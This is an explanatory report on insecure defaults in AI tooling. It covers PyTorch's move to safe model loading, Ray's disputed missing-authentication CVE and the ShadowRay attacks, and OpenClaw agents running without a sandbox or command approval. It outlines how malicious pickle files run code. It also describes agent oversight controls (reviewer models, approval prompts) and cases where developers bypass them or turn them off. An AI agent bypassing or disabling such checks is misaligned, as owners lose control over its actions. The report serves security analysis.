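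Senator Margaret Hassan described Hugging Face's later response in a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Citing WIRED, she wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers adopted safeguards and was working on it. The company had also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried to do so, and how many apps it had removed.

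Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of an app. The company's position is more plausible than he suggests for Spaces in general, because outside developers write them in many different ways. On its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) project page, AI Forensics announced on 5 August a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face could still use such a test to find the worst apps without inspecting every request, and then disable them or require a filter.

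*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) presented the findings as a gap in the EU's ban on nudification apps, because the tools do not need to be apps. The final law is broader than the article suggests and could cover many Spaces.

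It is less clear whom regulators would hold responsible, since the provider may be the hobbyist who wrote the Space and not the company that runs it. Gorwa and Veale, writing before the ban, found that the AI Act treated model-hosting platforms as neither developers nor users of AI. They noted that Hugging Face still had a duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to enforce its terms proportionately, and those terms already prohibit sexual images made without consent.

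## PyTorch's change to safe loading of model files

The disputes at Hugging Face concerned what a hosted model could produce. A model file can also harm the person who downloads it, because files saved in the usual way can run code on the computer that opens them. PyTorch, the library that many open-source models depend on, did not protect users from this by default until January 2025. Its maintainers had offered the protection as an option for more than two years and had warned users for six months before the change.

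### How a model file can run code

PyTorch's functions for saving and loading models, torch.save and torch.load, rely on pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. Pickle can store almost any Python object. It writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them when someone opens the file:

1. An instruction in the file names a function or class.
2. Python imports it.
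3. A later instruction runs it, using values that the file also supplies.

An ordinary model file names a function that rebuilds a tensor, a grid of numbers. A malicious file can instead name a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, so the victim does not have to use the model.

PyTorch maintainer Mikayla Gawarecki described a real attack that used model files in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on the project's developer forum. An intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had attacked the training of large models by hiding code in checkpoints, which save a model's state during training.

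The protective setting, weights_only, changes the second step. According to the comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, a restricted loader checks each name against a fixed list and stops with an error if the name isn't there, rather than letting Python import whatever the file specifies. The original list covered numbers, text, true-or-false values, simple collections such as lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own tensor types.

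That is enough for a state dict, a table of a model's numbers. For a small layer with four inputs and two outputs, the state dict stores eight weights and two biases under the names "weight" and "bias". A developer can also save the whole layer as a Python object, but the file then refers to the layer's class, and the restricted loader rejects it. PyTorch's documentation page *Serialization semantics* recommends saving only the state dict, but many developers had not done so.

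### From optional setting to default

PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` setting for safe loading in 2022 but left it off by default. In the note on the change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, they wrote that it addressed an earlier GitHub issue "to some extent". Edward Yang, a core maintainer, approved the change. The developers also added an environment variable, a setting outside the program's code, so that an organisation could force safe loading without editing each program, but everyone else had to know about the option to use it.

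The warning came with version 2.4 in July 2024. Until then, PyTorch could not distinguish users who had chosen False, meaning no protection, from those who had chosen nothing. In PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only*, the developers separated the two by changing the unset value from False to None, which still loaded files the old way but displayed a warning. The warning said that a malicious file could run code and that the default would change "in a future release", and it recommended safe loading for any file the user did not fully control. Alban Desmaison, another core maintainer, approved the change.

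Gawarecki announced the switch in November 2024. It appeared first in the nightly builds, which are daily test versions, and then in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025. PyTorch (2025) described it as an important security improvement and a breaking change.

| Version | Release date | If the user sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 28 October 2022 | Files can run code; safe loading is available as an option |
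| 2.4 | 24 July 2024 | Files can run code, and a warning appears |
| 2.6 | 29 January 2025 | The restricted loader refuses anything not on its list |

Unlike Meta's removal of the Llama 2 safety prompt, PyTorch's change would prevent working programs from opening their own files. The warning gave the programs' developers six months to prepare.

Some projects prepared before the default changed. In September 2024 a developer of deepmd-kit, software for simulating molecules, tested safe loading and found that the program's saved files contained one number, the learning rate, in a format from NumPy, another Python library. The learning rate controls how fast a model trains. njzjz (2024) and colleagues first changed how the program saved files and left the breaking change to loading for later, so files saved in the meantime would already open under the stricter rule.

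But the person who sees a warning when running a program often can't fix the code that caused it. Some of PyTorch's own code triggered the new warning, and the developers had to correct this in the next update, according to *pypi torch 2.4.1*, a copy of PyTorch's release notes.

Developers could also silence the warning by writing either True or False into their code. *Add explicit parameters for torch.load* made the setting explicit in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, in response to the warning. The later change of default has no effect where a project has written False, so a warning period can lead some projects to lock in the old, unsafe behaviour just before the default improves.

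### What the change broke

Nobody replied to Gawarecki's announcement on the developer forum, although the page had at least 8,800 views. After the release, people whose programs had stopped working resisted the change with bug reports and small patches.

After upgrading PyTorch, a user could no longer load FastSAM, a model that outlines the objects in a picture, and got the error "Weights only load failed". FastSAM's official file contains custom classes written by Ultralytics, the company whose software loads it. The user proposed writing weights_only=False in both places where the company's code loads such files, and pointed out that this file came from an official source. But the edit would also have removed the protection from any other file loaded through the same function, torch_safe_load.

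A volunteer who packages torchsnapshot, a library for saving models during training, hit the same error and also turned the protection off by changing one line, according to *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*. vviitani-amd proposed turning it off throughout fairseq, a toolkit for language and speech models, to keep the code "working in the same way as previously".

Downstream projects could also delay the change for their users. Lightning, a popular library built on PyTorch, adopted the new default only in its own version 2.6, in late 2025. Developers of a weather-forecasting project then had to set weights_only to False, ten months after PyTorch released the change.

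PyTorch's developers had supplied several tools to make the safer choice practical:

- The error message names the class that the loader refused and explains how to add it to the list of permitted types, either permanently or for one stretch of code.
- A function lists every unapproved class in a file without loading it. It can miss types that appear only during loading, including some of NumPy's.
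- TorchFix, a separate program, searches a project's code for places that do not state the setting.
- Two environment variables help people who can't edit the code. One forces safe loading everywhere, even where a programmer wrote False. The other restores unsafe loading, but only where the programmer wrote nothing.

The design of the two variables favours safety, because a company can use them to override a programmer's unsafe setting but can't accidentally override a safe one. The error message is less well designed. Its first suggestion is to set `weights_only` to False, with a note that this will likely work but should be done only if the file comes from a trusted source. The second suggestion, permitting a single class, takes more work. A developer with a deadline will probably take the first, as the people who repaired torchsnapshot and fairseq did.

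The switch still helped these projects by making the unsafe choice visible in the code, where a reviewer could challenge it. Previously, their code had opened files unsafely because nobody had considered the question.

### Who made the decision

PyTorch's governance document sets out a hierarchy:

- Module maintainers look after one part of the software and approve changes to it.
- Core maintainers set the project's overall direction. They can veto any decision by module maintainers, and the document expects them to give their reasons publicly.
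- A lead core maintainer decides when the core maintainers cannot agree. Three quarters of the core maintainers can remove that person.

Under PyTorch's rules, a change that breaks existing code requires a public GitHub issue for discussion, but core and module maintainers make the final decision. Users can argue and propose alternatives but have no vote. By contrast, Hugging Face's ethical guidelines for Diffusers left open who would settle a dispute.

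The PyTorch Foundation has a governing board of company representatives. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as its first members. The governance document strictly separates this business side from technical decisions. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company can buy one.

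The maintainers decided how to handle safe loading, and the foundation's board had no formal part in the decision. PyTorch's list of maintainers for version 2.6 included seven core maintainers, among them Yang and Desmaison, who approved the option and the warning. Gawarecki was a module maintainer for torch.nn, which contains the building blocks of neural networks. The list had no module for saving and loading files, so no separate group of maintainers was responsible for the loading function.

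Meta kept more practical influence than the rules suggest. According to the governance document's FAQ, approved changes had to pass through Facebook's internal systems, which only its employees could operate. This was listed as a limitation that the project hoped to remove. There is no sign that Meta used this control to steer the decision, but an outsider could hardly have completed the change alone.

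*Lead Core Maintainer Change* reports that the core maintainers voted in May 2026 to make Desmaison lead core maintainer after Soumith Chintala stepped down. Desmaison, who approved the warning, now makes the final decision in disputes of this kind.

### Security flaws in safe loading

In April 2025, less than three months after the switch, a CVE revealed that safe loading could still let a malicious file run code, even with weights_only set to True. Ji'an Zhou, a security researcher, had found the flaw, which affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates it 9.3 out of 10, or critical.

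The flaw mattered most to users who had turned the setting on, because those who had left it off were already exposed to ordinary pickle attacks. Zhou's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, noted that PyTorch's official documentation had treated the setting as safe and that people turned it on for that reason. Anyone who had upgraded to version 2.6 by April had both the fix and the new default.

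A second flaw did affect people who relied on the new default. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published in January, describes this flaw, which Zhou also found. The restricted loader did not check some instructions and sizes properly, so a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. Someone who had installed version 2.6 a year earlier and changed nothing was vulnerable even though they were using safe loading. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.

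The new default is still preferable to the old one despite both flaws. Ordinary pickle runs code as a normal part of the format, so an attacker needs no flaw to exploit it, whereas attacking the restricted loader requires finding a mistake, which the maintainers can repair. The new default becomes harmful, however, if people treat it as a guarantee and open files they would otherwise have avoided.

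Changing a default also does not protect people who do not upgrade. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not leave that version described copying ten changes from 2.6 into it and getting a series of errors. Someone replied that fixing such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!"

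Maintainers can reasonably decline to repair every old version. The reply's rule against loading untrusted files is harder to accept, because downloading models from strangers is a large part of what people do on Hugging Face's Hub. The rule leaves users to judge which of thousands of uploaders to trust.

Until January 2026, one function in Hugging Face's Transformers library did not explicitly request safe loading and relied on a PyTorch feature that does nothing in versions before 2.6. The developers added the explicit setting in *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*. A downstream project that supports old versions of PyTorch cannot rely on the new default and has to set safe loading itself.

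PyTorch's maintainers have become more cautious about what they promise. In October 2025 Gawarecki added descriptions of the limits of weights_only to the documentation and the security policy. The policy, *SECURITY.md*, advises people to run untrusted models in a sandbox. It also states that another file format, safetensors, "gives the most safety but is the most restricted in what it supports".

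### The safetensors format

PyTorch's setting keeps the old pickle format but limits what the loader will do with it. Hugging Face instead designed a new format, safetensors, that contains no instructions to follow. A safetensors file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists each tensor's name, type and shape, and the rest is raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* explains that the company wanted a way to share weights that could not execute code. It had considered pickle's danger acceptable when the field was small, but not once people were sharing models openly on a large scale.

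The format can't store arbitrary Python objects, so a developer who wants to save more than tensors must store the rest separately. In exchange, programs can read tensors directly from disk and load one part of a model without the others. Those advantages gave people a reason to switch even if they never thought about security.

Before making the safetensors format their default, its backers had the security company Trail of Bits examine it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, addressed their report to people at Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Their main finding was that a file could be valid in two formats at once. Such a file might look harmless to a security scanner that reads it in one format but behave differently in a program that reads it in the other.

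Accounts differ on who commissioned the audit. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered it in close collaboration with the other two organisations. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) names EleutherAI as the client. None of the three has published how they divided the cost. All of them wanted to adopt the format, so they had an interest in a favourable result, but they hired outside specialists and published the full report. The auditors spent two weeks on the work, which is short for a large program but more reasonable for a format this simple.

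The three organisations then moved towards making safetensors their default. Hugging Face was well placed to do this because it runs both the Hub and the libraries that many people use to save models, and it didn't need agreement from PyTorch's maintainers. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the Hub, so a typical user gets the protection without choosing it.

The move also introduced a new risk. Hugging Face ran a bot that converted old pickle files and proposed the new version to each model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a weakness that would have let an attacker use the bot to propose altered models. The bot was an attractive target because owners had good reason to accept its proposals.

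In April 2026 Hugging Face contributed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, where it joined PyTorch, DeepSpeed and three other projects, as SecurityBrief reported. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face called this a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

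In version 2.13, released in July 2026, torch.load can open safetensors files directly, according to PyTorch (2026). Users previously had to install a separate library. The developers label the feature as not yet stable, and torch.save still writes pickle by default. A beginner who follows PyTorch's basic instructions therefore produces files in the riskier format, though the person who opens them now has some protection.

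### Unsafe defaults that remain

Other parts of PyTorch have needed similar changes. Its torch.hub feature downloads models with the code that runs them. By default, it used to run code from unfamiliar sources after showing only a warning. Since version 2.11, it asks the user to confirm first, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*. In March 2026, ez-lbz reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* that a separate function for loading exported models could still fall back on ordinary pickle.

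In a post listed as *Could PyTorch use language editions to remove old footguns?*, Yang (2026) wrote that some hazardous defaults persist because changing them would break existing code. He wondered about borrowing the idea of editions from programming languages. The maintainers would group several safer defaults into a numbered edition, and each project would state which edition it follows.

Editions would spare developers a series of separate breaking changes, and old programs would keep working. But developers who never chose a newer edition would keep the old, unsafe defaults, much as most users did with weights_only between 2022 and 2025. Editions would protect new projects best if PyTorch gave them the latest edition automatically and required developers of older projects to explicitly choose anything less safe.

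## Ray's missing authentication and a disputed vulnerability

By default, Anyscale's open-source framework Ray did not check who was sending it commands. Anyscale denied that this unsafe default was a flaw, whereas PyTorch's maintainers agreed that their old default was dangerous and spent more than two years replacing it. Attackers took over machines running Ray in at least two campaigns before Anyscale began to change the default.

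### What Ray does

Ray spreads the work of a Python program over many machines. Companies use it to train and run AI models that are too large for one computer. The machines form a cluster, and one of them, the head node, coordinates the others. For example, to test 100 versions of a model on 20 machines, a developer sends the program to the head node, and Ray divides the tests among the machines and collects the results.

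People control a cluster through its dashboard, a web page that shows what the machines are doing, and through the Jobs API, which lets other programs submit work. A job can contain any code, including operating system commands, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run code on the cluster. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) showed that such a person could also read stored files, delete other people's jobs and, in a typical cloud installation, try to obtain the credentials for the owner's cloud account.

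### Anyscale's trusted-network argument

On 30 November 2023, Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* that Ray's main purpose is to run whatever code users submit, so access has to be controlled outside the cluster. It held the cluster's owner responsible for keeping untrusted machines away with a firewall or private network. Anyscale wrote that the lack of authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

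The company also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect their network, leaving them with a "facade of security". Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, reported that the feature was also delayed because it would be complex to build and might be a breaking change.

Anyscale conceded in the same post that reasonable people could disagree. It promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence, but gave no date.

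The argument is coherent, but Anyscale did not apply it to the clusters it ran itself for the hosted version of Ray that it sells. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) says those clusters had authentication enabled. A hosted service needs a login more than a machine on a private network does, but the company evidently thought authentication worth having where it was responsible for the result.

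### How the CVE came to be disputed

Bishop Fox reported the missing authentication and two other flaws to Anyscale on 28 August 2023. At about the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell sent two reports of the problem to huntr, a platform where the security company Protect AI collects reports of flaws in AI software. Huntr closed both because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional.

Five flaws in Ray became public that November. Anyscale fixed four and contested the fifth, the missing authentication, which entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labelled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray's documentation says the software is meant only for strictly controlled networks. The CVE Program does not decide which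 side of such a dispute is right.

Oligo Security reported that many of the automated scanners companies rely on ignore disputed entries, although it did not say how many it had checked. It also found that Google's OSV database did not contain the Ray entry, despite its severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A security team could therefore run Ray with no authentication and get no warning from its scanner.

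OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw and marks it as disputed. For years no version of Ray fixed it, so a scanner that included it could not show a version to upgrade to, and the user had to check the network instead.

Bishop Fox originally swapped the CVE numbers of two of the three flaws it reported, and corrected the mistake on 4 December 2023. NVD's official entry still classifies the missing authentication as server-side request forgery, which is the type of the other swapped flaw. This is probably left over from the swap, and it could mislead anyone who sorts vulnerabilities by type.

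### The ShadowRay attacks disclosed in 2024

In March 2024 Oligo Security disclosed that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on the clusters' expensive processors. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. The compromised machines also held passwords, database credentials and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe.

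The earliest sign of an attack is from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the CVE existed. The disputed label therefore cannot explain how the campaign began, though it may have helped the attackers go unnoticed later.

Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in its headline and hundreds of compromised clusters in the report itself. Both can be true, since each cluster contains many machines. The company also estimated that the affected computing power might be worth almost a billion dollars, based on clusters it had observed over a few weeks, but it did not publish the calculation. The highest cloud price it quoted was $858,480 a year for one machine, and at that price a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate is of the hardware's possible value, and the victims' losses may have been much smaller.

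Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported a much lower count of 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. Censys scans the internet for reachable machines. If it counted mainly head nodes, there could have been thousands more machines behind those 315 hosts. Some owners may also have closed off their clusters by then, because Oligo had been notifying companies. The two counting methods differ too much to establish how many machines the attackers controlled.

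### The 2025 campaign

A second campaign, which may have been active since September 2024, came to light in November 2025. Oligo's report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), described new attackers who used captured clusters to find and infect others. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed the malware, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub removed that copy a week later, which delayed them by less than a day.

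The report gives two figures for Ray servers exposed to the internet, "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000", both from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The researchers confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, without saying how many, and some were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

The reported growth is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the 2025 figure with "the few thousand" servers seen in 2024. That would be an increase of perhaps fiftyfold or more, but they describe it as tenfold in the caption to their chart. Exposure probably grew a great deal after OSV and other databases had begun to list the flaw, so better labelling alone was evidently not enough to keep Ray off the open internet.

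### Documentation, a checking tool and tokens

Anyscale first responded in late 2023 by strengthening the documentation's warnings about exposing Ray. After Oligo presented evidence of attacks, Anyscale released the *Ray Open Ports Checker* on 27 March 2024. The tool tests whether outsiders can connect to a cluster's internal ports, the numbered channels through which its machines communicate. If they can, it warns that the configuration is "extremely unsafe" and recommends shutting the cluster down once the owner has confirmed the result.

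Ray 2.11 then included the check as a built-in command, according to Ray's *Releases*. Owners still had to know about the risk to run it, and those unaware of it were in the most danger.

Ray 2.52, released on 26 November 2025, added built-in authentication more than two years after Bishop Fox's report. All the machines in a cluster share a secret string, called a token, and Ray rejects any request without it. Anyscale announced the feature in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), three days after Oligo published its report on the new campaign. Work on the feature must have started before Oligo's report, so the report cannot have prompted it, though the 2024 attacks may have.

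Saglam wrote that authentication would at first "ship as an opt-out". But it was off by default in Ray 2.52, so users who didn't turn it on had no more protection than before.

### A second CVE over the default

Earlier complaints had been that Ray lacked authentication. The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh now objected that the developers had written it but left it off by default. VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, entered the flaw in the CVE catalogue on the day of the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Leitschuh with the report and scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10.

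VulnCheck withdrew the entry six days later at the request of MITRE, the non-profit that handles such disputes for the CVE Program. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the report "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model", and the entry conflicted with the CVE from 2023.

This ruling went further than the disputed label, because it used Anyscale's own account of how people should deploy Ray as the test of whether the default was a flaw. Under that test, a software maker can defend almost any missing protection by stating in advance that users must supply it themselves. But the opposite rule would fill the catalogue with complaints about software that is safe when used as intended.

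The withdrawal did not reach every database. OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) reproduces GitHub's advisory about the same default, which remained listed in 2026 as critical.

### The default in late 2026

Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turned authentication on by default for clusters that a Python program starts on its own machine. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 is scheduled to do the same for all clusters. In late November, the newest release listed on PyPI was 2.60.1.

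| Ray version | Cluster started by a program on one machine | Head node started from the command line |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token authentication | No token authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off, but available | Off, but available |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On; Ray creates a token if none exists | On if the machine already has a token; otherwise off, with a warning |
| 2.61 (planned) | On | On; Ray will not start without a token |

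Users can turn authentication off in every version of Ray that includes it. From version 2.61, a head node that starts without authentication will log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it, according to Ray's documentation for the coming release.

The gradual change protects Ray on laptops before Ray on servers. People who run Ray across several machines usually start the head node from the command line, and in versions 2.59 and 2.60 that still creates a cluster without authentication if nobody has created a token. These multi-machine clusters are also the most likely to be reachable from the internet.

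The order is practical because a program on one machine can create a token and use it at once, whereas a large cluster needs the same token on every machine and on every computer that sends it work. Ray's launching tool will distribute the token automatically in 2.61, but people who set up their machines by hand will have to copy it before they upgrade. Like PyTorch's maintainers, Ray's developers announced the breaking change in advance.

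As with PyTorch, people who do not upgrade keep the old default. In the quarter around the release of 2.59, at least 53% of downloads were of versions 2.53 to 2.58, which have authentication off by default, according to pepy.tech's *ray*. This figure is a poor measure of how quickly people are upgrading, because most of the quarter came before 2.59 and the count includes automated downloads.

### Who made the decision

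Outsiders reported the flaw, argued about it in public and filed a second CVE, but Anyscale appears to have decided when Ray would get authentication and when it would be on by default. In August 2026, Saglam wrote for the company in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that "we are actively working toward making token authentication the default" (Saglam, 2026).

Anyscale contributed Ray to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, a month before token authentication appeared. Anyscale's staff still announced Ray's security plans after the move, and they did not attribute the new default to the foundation in those announcements.

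### How far deployers are responsible

Anyscale had warned people to keep Ray off untrusted networks, and those who did were safe from both ShadowRay campaigns. Its doubts about relying on a login also have some merit, because an owner who relies on a token and opens the cluster to the internet is still taking a risk. According to Ray's documentation, tokens do not expire, and an eavesdropper can read them if the connection is not encrypted.

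But Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for deploying on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing groups of machines, encouraged people to make the dashboard accept connections on every network interface. This removes one barrier to access from the internet, though a firewall may still block outsiders. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo had not heard of the CVE and did not know that the dashboard included the Jobs API.

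In the forum post *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user running a small cluster by hand had worked out that Ray 2.6 had no authentication, but could not find a way to limit which network interface it used.

The strongest evidence against relying on a trusted network is a flaw that affected developers who ran Ray only on their own computers. A malicious web page open in some browsers could get past Ray's checks and run commands on the machine. A firewall against incoming connections would not have helped, because the request came from the developer's own browser. Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026. Saglam acknowledged that a token would have stopped this kind of attack.

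Nobody knows how many Ray clusters exist, so the number of exposed servers does not show what share of deployers ignored the warning. That share may be small, but the internet scan by Hou and colleagues suggests that a safer default would have protected many of those deployers.

A documented warning may settle whether Anyscale or the cluster's owner is to blame, but other people are also harmed. The credentials on the compromised machines gave access to company databases and payment accounts, and the customers whose data was in them had no say in how anyone configured Ray.

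## OpenClaw and AI agents that run without a sandbox

Unlike Ray, which runs code that people send to it, OpenClaw runs commands that a language model chooses, often on the computer where its owner keeps personal files and passwords. Its sandbox is off by default, and the maintainers have left it off through more than a thousand security reports and a major overhaul of the program.

### What OpenClaw does

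OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks as well as answer questions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) compares it to a digital secretary. People use it to organise their email, manage their calendars and write code. A typical task works like this:

1. The owner sends a request through a chat app such as Telegram or Slack.
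2. The Gateway, a program that keeps running on the owner's computer or a server, passes the request to a language model.
3. The model chooses a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page.
4. OpenClaw uses the tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

It can also work on a schedule while its owner is asleep.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac and launched it in November 2025. The project was previously called Clawd and Moltbot. By mid-February 2026, about 200,000 GitHub users had starred it, according to the security company AISLE. The United Nations University reports 363,000 stars for April. Few open-source projects have attracted so much interest so quickly, though stars don't measure how many people use the software.

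### The main protections and their defaults

| Protection | Latest documented default | Known change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for the agent's tools | Off | None |
| Approval before a command runs | Off | Apparently stricter before April |
| Network access to the Gateway | Only from the same machine, except in container images | None since February |
| Restrictions on senders | Unknown senders get a pairing code; the owner lists permitted groups | Local setup began to keep each sender's conversation separate |
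| Vetting of add-ons | The user must approve what an external plugin can do | Since March, a failed or alarming code scan blocks installation |

OpenClaw's defaults for outsiders are cautious. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the assistant receives a code, and the assistant ignores the message until the owner approves it, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page. By default, versions up to 2026.2.9 already accepted network connections only from the machine they ran on, according to a GitLab advisory.

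Many installations were nevertheless open to the internet. Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January (SecurityWeek, 2026), and UNU reports 135,000 for early 2026. Some owners probably changed the network setting to reach the assistant from elsewhere. Others may have installed OpenClaw from a container image, a ready-made package that accepts outside connections by default. A reachable installation may still require a password, so these figures do not show how many a stranger could have taken over.

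The defaults for the agent itself are much looser. When the project was called Moltbot, the login company Auth0 published a guide that told users to turn on the sandbox. According to OpenClaw's introductory page, tools in the owner's main conversation still run directly on the computer unless the owner configures sandboxing.

### Why the sandbox is off

With the sandbox on, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. By default, the container has no network connection and no access to the agent's usual working folder, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration* reference. The Gateway stays outside the container. OpenClaw's developers describe the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", but say it limits the damage when the model does "something dumb".

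These settings would defeat much of the program's purpose. An assistant can't book a table without a network connection or organise its owner's files without access to them. To turn the sandbox on for everyone, the maintainers would therefore have to decide which folders and websites an ordinary user's agent may reach. Owners would also need Docker, a common program for running containers, or an equivalent.

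As a compromise, OpenClaw lets owners sandbox every conversation except the main one, so the assistant has full access when its owner is talking to it but not in group chats. This is still optional. OpenClaw's security-checking command also checks for cases where an owner has configured the container but left the sandbox off, which means the container settings have no effect.

Steinberger's own explanation, in the OpenClaw blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, is that the program is for one trusted person per agent. People who share an agent with someone they do not trust also give that person the agent's access to their tools. He advised groups to use separate agents and turn sandboxing on.

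AutoGen is Microsoft's open-source framework for building applications from several cooperating agents. In early 2024 its developers made the opposite choice and set code to run in a Docker container by default. This was a breaking change for anyone without Docker, who had to install it or turn the protection off.

The change was easier for AutoGen than it would be for OpenClaw. AutoGen's users were mostly developers, who can easily install Docker, and much of the code its agents write can run fine in a container. OpenClaw's users want an assistant that can reach their real files and accounts. AutoGen's example shows that a project can impose a sandbox on existing users, but not that a personal assistant would remain useful inside one.

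### Running commands without asking

Another way to restrain an agent is to require its owner's approval before it runs a command. OpenClaw can do this, but its April 2026 page *Exec approvals* describes running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior". The word "now" implies that an earlier version was stricter. The developers call the setting YOLO, short for "you only live once".

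The April page gave contradictory defaults for commands that need approval when nobody is available to give it. According to one passage, OpenClaw refused these commands, but according to another it allowed them. By July, OpenClaw refused them unless the owner had chosen otherwise. That is safer, but it has little effect on installations that never ask for approval.

In OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the developers introduced an optional setting called auto, which asks a person only about some commands:

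1. A command that matches a list of permitted commands runs at once.
2. Any other command goes to a reviewer, which is a language model that can be different from the agent's own.
3. The reviewer can allow a low-risk command to run once.
4. If the reviewer is unsure, fails or takes too long, a person decides.

Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day and 150 are on the permitted list. Asking about the rest would interrupt the owner 50 times. If the reviewer allowed 45 of them, the owner would have only five to consider and be more likely to read them properly.

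"We are not changing the default today," the developers wrote. They would consider making auto the default for more users if it proved useful, but wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice". Operator choice is a weak reason for caution, because an owner could turn auto off with one setting. Better reasons are that a reviewer can make mistakes and that each review requires another request to a language model, which usually costs money.

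By July 2026, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* page recommended auto for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default". Users still had to select it themselves, because the program installed with YOLO as its default.

The AI company Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Code, its commercial coding agent. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers responded by bypassing the checks altogether. In August 2026 the company made automatic review the default on most of its subscription plans, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

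Anthropic's reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts that appear too often, is a good argument against asking about every command, but it does not justify never asking when a reviewer can handle most commands. The evidence of how much prompts slow people down is also weak. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes "permission fatigue" at the software company Gusto, but it is a customer story that promotes Anthropic's own feature.

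A cautious default can also disappear when one program starts another. Paperclip, an open-source tool for coordinating teams of agents, reportedly started the agents with permission prompts turned off in September 2026. As with image filters, users get the setting of the last program in the chain.

### The reports that maintainers rejected

Much of the dispute over OpenClaw's defaults took place through security reports. Steinberger wrote that the project had received 1,309 reports through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 (87%) of the 109 reports of alleged critical flaws.

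Many of those rejections were surely right. Steinberger gave the example of a report claiming that because the agent runs commands, it must have a flaw that lets attackers run them. Agents are meant to run commands. But 535 flaws were published in 110 days, almost five a day, so reporters were also finding real problems.

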